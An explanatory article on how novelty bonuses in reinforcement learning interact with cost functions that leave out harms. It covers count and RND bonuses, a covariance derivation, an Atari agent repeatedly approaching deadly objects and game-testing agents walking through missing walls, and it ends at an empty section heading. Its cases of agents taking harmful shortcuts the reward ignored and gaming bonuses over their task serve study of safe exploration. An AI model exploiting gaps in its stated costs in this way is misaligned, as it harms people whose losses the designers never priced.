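# Novelty-seeking agents and incomplete cost specifications

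## What a novelty bonus rewards and what a cost function leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state (a square on a board, a frame of a video game, the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, moves to another state and receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to maximise the total reward.

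Designers often add a novelty bonus and a cost function to this scheme. If they fear that the agent will never stumble on the reward, they add a novelty bonus, also called an intrinsic or curiosity reward, for reaching states it has rarely visited. If they fear that it will do damage, they use a cost function to penalize harmful states. The two can work against each other because the states with the largest bonus may be the ones whose harm the cost function understates. The bonus may then steer the agent into damage that the designers did not account for.

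### The bonus

The task reward, meaning the reward for the job itself, is often too sparse to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must find its way through trap-filled rooms where points are rare, and most early agents scored close to zero on average. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a novelty bonus, and within 50 million frames their agent regularly got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

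The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. A state that the agent has visited $n$ times earns $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four, and 0.1 after a hundred. The square root makes the bonus shrink in step with the agent's uncertainty, because confidence intervals around its estimates of what happens in a state narrow at the same rate. In small environments where states recur, a bonus of this form balances exploring and collecting known rewards near-optimally, according to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

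Plain counts fail in large environments, because almost no frame of a video game repeats exactly. Bellemare and colleagues inferred a "pseudo-count" from a model that assigns a probability to each frame. If observing a frame once more raises its probability from 2% to 3%, the frame was new to the model, and their formula gives a pseudo-count of about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. On Atari, the bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. An entirely new frame therefore gets a bonus of 0.5, and a frame with a pseudo-count of 1 gets about a tenth of that.

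Other bonuses use prediction error, giving the agent more reward where a model trained on its past experience predicts badly. The best known is random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018).

### The combined score

With a cost function added, the number that the agent tries to make large is

$$\text{score}(s) = r(s) + \beta\, b(s) - \lambda\, c(s).$$

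Here $s$ is a state, $r$ the task reward, $b$ the novelty bonus and $c$ the stated cost, which is the harm that the cost function assigns to the state. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much novelty and stated cost count relative to task reward. The first two terms are standard, and *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses their sum for every method it compares.

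Many safety researchers prefer to keep cost out of the sum and use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a budget on total cost. In practice, training usually puts cost back into the sum with a weight $\lambda$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the common method raises $\lambda$ whenever the policy exceeds its budget, so unsafe behaviour is penalised more and more heavily. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) credits separating cost from reward with preventing agents from accepting harm in pursuit of reward. That is true only of harm to which the cost function assigns a cost. Visits to a harmful state with a stated cost of zero use none of the budget, so they don't raise $\lambda$, however many there are.

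In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) used all three terms to train a robot hand to press a block without striking it. With only the task reward and a penalty for impact, the hand learned to touch nothing, so they added a bonus for surprise. In a separate simulated test of exploration, with no task reward, the maximum force per trial ranged from 5 to 15 newtons for policies trained on surprise alone, and from 0 to 5 when the penalty was added. The test included no policies trained without the bonus, so it does not show how much of the impact came from curiosity. The penalty used touch sensors that measured impact directly, so the experiment did not test a harm that a cost function overlooks.

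Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding surprise about the penalty itself, but deliberately shrank this bonus wherever the penalty was large. They reasoned that without this correction, a violent blow would have become acceptable if the model predicted it badly enough. So a bonus can outweigh even a cost that the designers stated, and no penalty offsets it where they stated none.

### Omission and extrapolation error

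Call the harm that the designers would assign to a state, had they considered it, the true cost $c^*(s)$. The missing cost is the shortfall,

$$m(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; c^*(s) - c(s)\bigr),$$

and a blind spot is any state, or region of states, where it is positive. The shortfall can arise in two ways, depending on where the cost function came from.

A hand-written cost function assigns zero cost to anything its designer did not list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small environment with such an omission. The agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a box stands in its way. If the agent takes the short path, it pushes the box into a place from which it can never move it back. A score hidden from the agent deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The visible reward leaves out this penalty,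 so the agent earns more of it by taking the short path.

Nothing in that environment rewards novelty, so omissions can do harm without a novelty bonus. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about $L$ attributes, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and a resource limit means that more of one attribute leaves less for the others. The paper proves that if optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. It also proves that, roughly, if the feasible worlds above any given level of human welfare form a bounded set and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes welfare below that level. Its example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community.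 Optimising only the first two raises overall welfare for a while and then lowers it.

Because resources are scarce, a machine with an incomplete cost function takes them away from whatever the function leaves out. A novelty bonus needs no such trade-off, since it directly rewards the agent for visiting neglected states.

Designers leave things out mostly for ordinary reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, which also fail to cover every contingency, and lists bounded rationality among the causes in both cases. It adds that a designer may sometimes leave a specification incomplete on purpose.

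A learned cost function is a model fitted to examples labelled by people, rather than a list. It assigns a cost to every state, including states unlike its training data. If it assigns one of those states too low a cost, the blind spot is an extrapolation error. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a predictor fitted to dirt, grass and target terrain assigns arbitrary values to lava, which its designer forgot might exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same failure in a traffic simulation. The proxy reward correlated well with the true reward on ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down when optimising the proxy produced cars that stopped indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

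If costs are never negative, a forgotten item can only make the stated cost too low, whereas a learned cost function can err in either direction. Only its underestimates count as missing cost; an overestimate just discourages the agent from doing something harmless. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes the same asymmetry in learned estimates of cumulative cost. Overestimates discourage exploration, which can be useful in dangerous regions, while underestimates may lead the agent to explore those regions too much.

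### What the bonus tracks

A novelty bonus rewards the agent only for reaching states it has seldom visited. The cost function may have been built or trained on those same states, and the designer may have foreseen them, so a state that is unfamiliar to the agent is not necessarily one where the cost function fails.

A novelty bonus depends on how familiar a place is to the agent, whether or not the cost function covers the hazards there. On a delivery robot's first morning in a new building, every corridor earns the full bonus, including those where the engineers carefully assigned a cost to every obstacle. A month later, the loading dock, which the engineers forgot, earns almost nothing because the robot has been there hundreds of times. The gap in the cost function is still as large as it was on the first day. What engineers foresee can also differ from what the training data contains.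 An engineer may foresee a fire but have no examples of one to train on. A data set may also happen to contain an accident that nobody foresaw, and the learned cost function may then assign it the right cost.

A visit count is an unreliable guide even to what the agent itself has yet to learn. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank, and play, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Each observation earns a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has met it before. They prove that for every scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy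 that maximises the bonus skips the inspection, because play produces more varied observations. The result concerns ideal policies in an environment built for the purpose, and it involves no costs. But if an agent can maximise the bonus without learning the one fact worth learning, there is little reason to expect the bonus to lead it to the gaps in somebody else's cost function.

The states a novelty bonus rewards can correlate with the states a cost function leaves out. Designers tend to write costs while watching typical behaviour and to collect labels from it, so atypical states are often both unvisited and badly described. This pattern is common enough to worry about, but it isn't guaranteed.

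### The covariance condition

A model with a single decision makes the dependence exact. Suppose the agent chooses one outcome $s$ from a finite set, with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{\,\text{score}(s)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\,\text{score}(s')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ governs how strictly the agent follows the score. The agent almost always takes the best outcome when $\tau$ is near zero and chooses almost at random when $\tau$ is high. One reason to use the exponential form is that it results from maximising the average score minus a penalty for departing from some reference behaviour, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) recall in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Here the reference is a uniform choice among the outcomes.

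Now raise $\beta$ slightly and hold everything else fixed, including the bonus $b(s)$ of each outcome. The logarithm of $p(s)$ changes at the rate $(b(s)-\bar b)/\tau$, where $\bar b$ is the average bonus under the current probabilities. Outcomes with an above-average bonus become likelier and the rest less likely. Multiplying each change by the missing cost $m(s)$ and adding up gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[m] \;=\; \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)\,\bigl(b(s)-\bar b\bigr) \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b,m)}{\tau}.$$

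The left side is the rate at which the expected missing cost, $\mathbb{E}[m]$, grows as novelty gains weight. The right side contains the covariance of the bonus and the missing cost, which is positive if outcomes with a larger bonus tend to have a larger missing cost, negative if they tend to have a smaller one, and zero if there is neither tendency. The covariance weights each outcome by its current probability, so an outcome with a very large missing cost that the agent almost never chooses contributes little at first and more as $\beta$ grows. A lower temperature magnifies the effect.

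Khalaf and colleagues derive the same identity for choosing among sampled answers of a language model, where the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the score used for selection. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a preprint, gives the same expression for how fast probability moves into a badly specified region. It adds that weaker selection slows this movement but isn't guaranteed to stop it unless the designers have information correlated with where that region lies. Lowering $\beta$ is limited in the same way, because it weakens the bonus but designers still don't learn whether the bonus was doing harm.

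A small invented example shows both signs. A cleaning robot has visited the hall 100 times, the kitchen 25 times and the cellar once, and it must choose where to go next. The count bonuses are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, respectively. Task rewards are equal, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1. In the first case, the only harm is a harm of 1 in the cellar, which the designers overlooked. In the second, they included the cellar's harm in full in the cost function but overlooked a harm of 1 in the hall, such as daily scraping of the floor.

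| | Cellar overlooked | Hall overlooked, cellar priced |
|---|---|---|
| Expected missing cost, no bonus ($\beta=0$) | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Expected missing cost, with bonus ($\beta=1$) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Expected true cost, no bonus | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Expected true cost, with bonus | 0.54 | 0.63 |

When the cost function describes the unfamiliar state badly, the bonus raises the harm omitted from that function by more than half. When the designers listed the rare disaster but overlooked the everyday nuisance, the bonus lowers the omitted harm because it draws the robot away from the hall. However, the last two rows show that total harm rises in the second case too, since the bonus also draws the robot towards the cellar despite the penalty there. A negative covariance between the bonus and the missing cost therefore does not guarantee safety. Whether the bonus raises total harm depends on its covariance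 with the true cost, to which the same derivation applies.

The formula also shows that a designer can help by reducing the missing cost specifically where the bonus is high. A pessimistic agent does roughly this when it assumes the worse plausible estimate of an uncertain state's cost. Raising $\lambda$ does not help with the overlooked cellar, because no room there has a stated cost to multiply.

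The model's main simplification is the fixed bonus. Real bonuses fall as the agent explores, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) argues that they should fall to zero, because a bonus that persists can pull the finished policy away from the task. In the example, 24 more trips to the cellar would lower its bonus to the kitchen's 0.2 and remove most of the attraction, but any harm from those trips would already have happened. We should therefore expect much of the harm from a fading bonus to occur during training, where an evaluation of only the finished policy would miss it.

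## An Atari agent that kept returning to dangerous objects

In 2018, researchers watching an agent play *Montezuma's Revenge* noticed that it often lingered near things that could kill it. The agent received a novelty bonus through random network distillation (RND). The researchers didn't quantify the behavior, so how much we can conclude from it depends on how the bonus worked and what the agent lost by dying.

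### How RND computes the bonus

RND uses two neural networks, each of which turns a game frame into a list of numbers. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. Its outputs are meaningless, but the same frame always produces the same output. The predictor network trains on the frames the agent has met and learns to reproduce the target's output for them. The bonus for reaching a frame $x$ is the squared error

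$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the predictor. On familiar frames the predictor has had practice, so the bonus is small. On an unfamiliar frame it has had no chance to learn the target's arbitrary answer, and the bonus is large.

Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the error on new images of that digit fell as its share of the training set grew. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, which would eliminate the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

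The size of the raw errors varies greatly between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total discounted bonus. They also rescaled the frames before passing them to the two networks, because a frozen target network cannot adapt to its inputs and may otherwise give almost the same output for every frame.

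The agent also estimates how much task reward and how much bonus lie ahead, and adds the two estimates. Because they are separate, each can have its own discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's weight for each step it lies in the future. In the main comparison this was 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Task reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%.

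### What a game over cost

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually stop counting future reward when a game ends. Burda and colleagues kept that rule for the task reward because without it, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this indefinitely. They dropped the rule for the novelty bonus, so the estimate of future novelty continued into the next game.

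They argued for this with a player called Alice, who is trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach a room she suspects is secret. If nothing after a game over counts for her, she may be too cautious to try. But if she fails, all she really loses is the time it takes to replay the opening, which no longer interests her much. The change did help exploration. Among agents trained on the bonus alone, those whose bonus continued after a game over found more rooms, and one run found 21. With task reward added, they still found more rooms, though average scores were about the same.

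This reduces how much of its future bonus the agent loses by dying. Suppose that after a game over the agent needs $k$ steps to get back to unexplored territory and earns no bonus on the way. Its future bonus is then worth $0.99^k$ of what it was before. The agent loses 18% of that value if the way back takes 20 steps, and 63% if it takes 100. Under the usual rule it would lose all of it. An agent that dies far from the start still loses much of its future bonus, but only because the bonus is delayed.

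The penalty for losing a single life was even smaller. The experiments did not treat it as the end of a game, and *Montezuma's Revenge* deducts no points for it and returns the player to the same room. Nobody had written a cost function, so the stated cost of touching a skull was zero.

### Skulls, laser gates and bridges

The agent's final mean score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 8,152 with RND, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500.

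Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over the first episode in which the agent picked up a torch, and they matched spikes in the bonus to events. Four spikes came when the agent lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Others came when it passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object, and the largest came when it picked up the torch. In that episode, at least, the bonus rose around danger as well as progress.

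Burda and colleagues observed that once the trained agent had obtained all the task reward it reliably could, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!*, but did not report how often the behaviour occurred or how many times the agent died in either game.

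The timing makes sense given the two estimates. When the agent can reach no more task reward, it loses none when the game ends, so only the bonus affects what it does. The only numerical sign of damage is small and comes from *Pitfall!*, which deducts points for some mishaps. The RND agent averaged −3 there, while the agent without a bonus averaged 0. The paper does not connect those lost points with the dangerous objects.

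### Does rarity explain it?

Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are difficult to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. An agent that touches a skull dies, so it spends few frames beside skulls and many on empty floor. If that is right, the bonus favoured hazards because they were dangerous, and any danger that cuts visits short would attract an agent in the same way.

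Rarity wears off, because each jump over the skull gives the predictor more frames of that jump to train on. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that RND's performance in a small maze dropped suddenly after about 400,000 steps. The paper attributes the drop to the bonus having vanished everywhere, which left the agent with no incentive to do anything. Rarity can sustain a habit only if something keeps the frames near the skull novel, or if everything else within reach becomes familiar sooner.

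The agent may return to these objects because they change, rather than because they are dangerous. The skull moves, the lasers switch on and off, and the bridges appear and disappear. Each visit combines a position of the agent with a phase of the object, which produces far more distinct frames than standing on bare floor does. One could distinguish the two explanations by putting a harmless moving object next to a deadly one and counting the agent's visits to each.

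Later measurements are relevant to this question but don't settle it. *RIDE* (2020) recorded the average bonus for each kind of action in a maze with boxes, keys and locked doors. RND gave fairly similar bonuses for all actions, and within an episode it often gave smaller bonuses for handling objects than for moving around. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) mapped where agents went when trained on a bonus alone. In one environment, the RND agents were drawn to the objects and explored thoroughly. In another, they mostly stayed in the central corridor and completed the task less than 0.6% of the time. RND therefore doesn't generally draw agents to objects, but none of the objects in these tests could hurt the agent.

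Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, cite the skulls as a case of agents becoming "risk seeking" and add that empirical study of such effects remains sparse. They say this happens when the easy *intrinsic* rewards run out, whereas the original observation concerned task reward. One of their own experiments uses Cliff Walking, a standard test in which the agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff along one edge. With RND, the agent never reached the goal because it kept earning intrinsic reward by exploring the grid, and its return was significantly lower than that of an agent with no bonus. The paper reports returns and episode lengths, but neither shows how often the agent fell.

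On a longer grid, 50 squares wide, average returns stayed below −100 both with RND and without any bonus. The researchers interpreted this as agents exploring for a while and then falling. Returns were slightly better with RND, but the difference could be due to chance. This is the closest available test of whether RND increases contact with danger, and it shows no sign of an increase. The cliff also carried a penalty, so it was not a danger that the reward left out.

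Forbes and colleagues also propose a remedy that gives the agent the bonus at each step, then subtracts the whole discounted total at the last step of the episode. They prove that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged as long as the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. In a maze with a locked door and a large bonus, agents trained with a version of this scheme settled on a solution after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus. Their solutions were also shorter, averaging 51 steps instead of 62.

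Under such a scheme, the agent would gain nothing in the long run by jumping over a skull forever. It would still encounter skulls while learning. The scheme preserves the optimal policy for the task reward, so if that reward ignores some harm, the policy does too. The scheme also offsets the bonuses at the end of each episode, whereas Burda and colleagues calculated the bonus return across episode boundaries.

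### Death as a return to familiar ground

A companion experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with no task reward. The bonus was the error of a model that predicts features of the next frame from features of the current one and the agent's action. They also removed the end-of-game signal, because an agent can often score well just by staying alive, and they wanted to test curiosity without that hint. Death then became a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

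The agents usually avoided dying because it sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a half-destroyed wall is more complicated than a new one. Running out of lives restores the new wall, so the agent tried to stay alive. Burda and colleagues do not report how often the agents died.

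The two findings are compatible. An agent that keeps jumping over a skull survives, and it earns the bonus by being close to death. If it dies, it returns to a familiar place and loses bonus. In both cases, the bonus for an accident depends on how novel its consequences are, regardless of the harm it does. In games the consequences are familiar because play restarts from the same place. Outside games, an accident often produces a scene the agent has never seen, such as a flooded room or a smashed shelf, and the same bonus would reward it.

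An agent that avoids ending the game may also avoid completing its task. *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a game in which the agent earns one point for finding a sword and another for killing a duck with it, which ends the game. The RND agent kept the game going for as long as possible and kept collecting the novelty bonus instead of settling on the two-point solution.

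### When the bonus rewards noise

Prediction error can also stay high in familiar states if the next frame is random. Experience can't make a random frame predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can collect that reward indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it. The agent's uncertainty about the static is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and never shrinks. A novelty bonus is supposed to track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive.

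In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

An environment can be noisy even when nobody has added a television to it. The RND paper includes an agent that received its bonus for errors in predicting the next frame's features. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400. To stop agents memorising a route, the researchers had given the game a one-in-four chance of repeating the previous action. The agent could therefore never predict whether its next step at the boundary between rooms would take it across.

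RND removes this source of error because its target network is fixed, so the output depends only on the frame that actually appears. However, a screen of random static keeps supplying frames on which the predictor has never trained. *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, OpenAI's blog post announcing the method, therefore went too far in calling RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

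*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) shows the effect in a grid world with a noisy television in one room. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal, and continued to do so after finding the goal. It covered 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the goal-trained agent, but the television's random displays counted as states, so the higher figure partly reflects distraction. Success fell only modestly, by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the goal-trained agent.

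Hou, An and Du (2025) found a larger loss in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. RND's coverage of the car's possible positions and speeds fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Since the car could not move while the noise was on, the agent could not explore during that time. Both figures are averages of five runs, and the results varied a good deal.

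Hou and colleagues propose to reward learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions have improved. One model predicts the next observation. A second model estimates how large the first model's error was, on average, before its latest update. The bonus is the expected old error minus the new one,

$$b_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon_t^{\text{old}}\bigr] - \varepsilon_t^{\text{new}},$$

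where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. For static, both terms are large and about equal, so the bonus is close to zero. For an unfamiliar corridor, the error drops as the agent learns, and the bonus is positive until there is nothing left to learn. With this bonus, coverage in MountainCar fell only from 76.5% to 67.0% when noise was available.

The averaging matters because, on a noisy input, the error also rises and falls by chance. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which also rewards improvement, found that an older version relying on a single sample of the earlier error gave spurious rewards for noise and could do worse than moving at random. The same paper also tested an agent whose bonus was raw prediction error. On a grid that was partly noise, the agent's share of visits to the predictable part fell from 11.2% early in training to essentially zero by step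 15,000.

Noise can make a bonus fail even when the agent knows the rule that generates the noise. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, an agent rewarded for surprise in their alarm example skips the inspection, just as the count-based agent does. They measure surprise as $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent had given to what it observed.

Attraction to noise changes where harm is likely. An agent stuck in front of a harmless television stays out of unexplored places where the cost function may omit some harms, so the covariance between the novelty bonus and the missing cost may be zero or negative. The covariance becomes positive if breaking things is the least predictable activity available. Attraction to noise may partly explain why the Atari agent kept returning to the skulls, since unreliable controls made the exact course of every jump random.

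A learning-progress bonus should stop rewarding those jumps once the agent's predictions stop improving, while RND may keep rewarding each slightly new frame. But neither bonus includes a term for harm, and an agent has the most to learn about a hazard when it first encounters it. Rewarding learning progress could therefore shorten the fixation but still reward the agent for initially approaching the hazard.

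## Game-testing agents that find missing walls

Game developers deliberately use novelty-seeking agents to find mistakes in game maps. A map can be too large for human testers to search completely, and it usually contains mistakes. One common mistake is a missing collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A wall without one looks normal on screen, but players can walk through it. An agent rewarded for going to new places may find such a wall before players do.

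### A reward for new positions

*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes such agents, which Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues built at the games company Electronic Arts (EA). Their test map was 500 metres square, and the agents had to jump, climb and ride elevators to reach much of it. The agents had no task, so the novelty bonus was their entire reward.

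The bonus counts visits to positions. Since an agent almost never stands in exactly the same place twice, the program keeps a list of points. An agent more than 5 metres from every listed point adds its own position to the list, with a count of 1. Otherwise the count $N_i$ of the nearest point goes up by one. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N_i}{500}\right),$$

so a new point earns about 0.5, a point with 250 visits earns half as much, and a point with 500 visits earns nothing. This is a much slower decline than that of a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus. It probably suits this set-up, in which 320 agents trained together and quickly ran up each other's counts.

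Each episode lasts one minute of play. The program then restarts the agent at a point on the list, favouring points with few visits, so later agents can start from remote places that earlier ones reached.

Gordillo and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the number of listed points by 25,000, their estimate of how many the map could hold. The agents took about 24 hours to cover 90% of the map. Agents that moved at random under the same restarting rule reached only the easily accessible areas.

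To find faults, the designers draw a boundary around the intended play area, and the program saves an agent's route when the agent crosses that boundary at a new place. One saved route went through a wall segment whose collision box the researchers had deliberately removed. Other data revealed mistakes nobody had planted. Agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, and at one corner the slope of the walls let them climb up without using the elevator. The places where episodes ended unusually often revealed every trap the researchers had planted and a gap they had left by accident.

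Crossing the boundary ends the episode, so an agent can't collect a bonus for exploring outside it. The agent probably finds holes in the boundary while covering the area inside. Gordillo and colleagues did not count the bugs that the random agents found, so their comparison shows that the bonus improves coverage, but not how many more bugs it exposes.

### Through the wall without a bonus

An agent can also find a missing wall because the gap helps it reach a goal. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for moving towards a goal and penalised it equally for moving away, with no novelty bonus. One wall on the map lacked a collision mesh, so the agent could pass through it.

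A scripted character that followed a map of the intended walking routes never used the gap. The learning agent wandered over the whole area early in training, and this trial and error was enough to find the gap. It then kept walking through the wall because the task reward favored the shorter route. The box-pushing agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* took its harmful shortcut for the same reason.

A second map contained five areas where a player would get stuck. Entering them gave the agents no advantage, but the positions where the agents ran out of time revealed all five. So agents don't need a novelty bonus to find gaps, even ones that don't benefit them. The bonus should matter more for gaps far from any goal, because an agent trained only on the task has less and less reason to go there as its route improves.

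### Exploring near human routes

Curiosity alone does not tell a tester which of the agent's many routes are suspicious. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, addressed this by combining curiosity with imitation of human players. CCPT stands for Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories. In their experiment, the agent had six recorded human routes to each of four goals that were hard to reach, and its reward was

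$$R = \alpha\, r_c + (1-\alpha)\, r_i + r_e.$$

The curiosity reward $r_c$ is the RND error, computed from the agent's position and movement. The imitation reward $r_i$ comes from a network trained to distinguish the human players' actions from the agent's. It ranges from 0 for an action typical of the agent to 1 for one typical of the humans. The task reward $r_e$ is 10 points for every step the agent spends inside the goal area.

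The program draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 before each episode and includes it in the agent's input. A single policy therefore learns to copy the human routes when $\alpha$ is near 0 and to look for other ways to the same goal when $\alpha$ is near 1.

After training, the program keeps the routes that reached the goal with $\alpha$ of at least 0.5. It averages the RND error along each route and flags those whose average exceeds a threshold. The imitative episodes keep the error low along the human routes, so a route that reaches the goal through less familiar areas has a higher average error.

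One flagged route went through a tiny stretch of wall that had no collision box. Another used a nearby prop to get over a wall, and a third exploited a glitch that allowed endless jumps. Sestini and colleagues note that the agent had learned to use this glitch rather than triggering it by chance.

The flag measures unfamiliarity, so it could go off on a legitimate but unusual route and miss a fault on a route that people normally take. The cleaning robot's overlooked damage was likewise in the hall it visited every day. Sestini and colleagues also warn that CCPT can miss bugs that are too far from the human routes.

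They compared CCPT with agents trained at fixed values of $\alpha$, on a map where they had planted bugs:

| Training reward | States covered (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT ($\alpha$ varies) | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix ($\alpha=0.5$) | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only ($\alpha=0$) | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only ($\alpha=1$) | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Agents with the curiosity bonus found ten bugs and agents without it found one, but the bonus may not explain the whole difference. The imitation reward also kept the agents without curiosity on the routes the designers intended, where bugs are least likely to appear. A fairer control would receive only the reward for reaching the goal, though this might also mislead, because Sestini and colleagues expected agents to come across that reward too rarely to learn much. Coverage is a poor substitute for counting bugs,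 since the agents in the table trained on curiosity alone covered the most ground but found fewer bugs than CCPT.

### Counting failures with novelty switched off

Software that tests controllers, such as self-driving programs in a simulator, offers a cleaner comparison. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, which makes small changes to a starting situation, runs the controller and records any crash. The controller never changes, and curiosity affects only which situations CureFuzz tries next. It prioritizes situations where the controller earns little reward, where a small change greatly alters the outcome, or where an RND-style error is high.

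He and colleagues removed the curiosity component and repeated the 12-hour tests. These are the average numbers of crashes found:

| Controller under test | With curiosity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 |
| Car trained by imitation | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268 | 46 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 85 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 658 | 367 |

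Curiosity increased the number of crashes by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4. The novelty signal clearly increased a measured kind of damage, but the damage was simulated and the tester was looking for it. Crashes were also defined in advance, so nobody had overlooked the harm.

The prediction error measures what is new to the tester, whose predictor starts untrained and has no information about the controller's training, so the result doesn't establish that unfamiliar situations are inherently more dangerous. Curiosity may have helped mainly by keeping the search from repeating itself. In the test with three agents, a rival method that concentrated on positions near the edge found 185 crashes, more than twice as many as CureFuzz, while covering less of the state space.

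A newer tool, RAID, rewards novelty between training runs. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used it to test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a pre-release version of EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty ordinary training runs produced only two ways of scoring. RAID trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for any goal resembling an earlier agent's, meaning the same type of shot from within 2 metres. Ten rounds of RAID produced the same two ways and eight more.

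When the researchers first ran RAID, six of its strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. They did not say which six, so it is unclear how many exploits the ordinary runs would have missed. RAID also missed some strategies itself, because it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, and some agents learned to score without shooting. Fuchs and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it is to define an exploit before seeing it.

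None of these game-testing studies compares bug counts between agents that differ only in whether they have a novelty bonus. CureFuzz makes that kind of comparison, but for a tester that chooses situations rather than an agent that explores a world.

### Two agents, and better coverage

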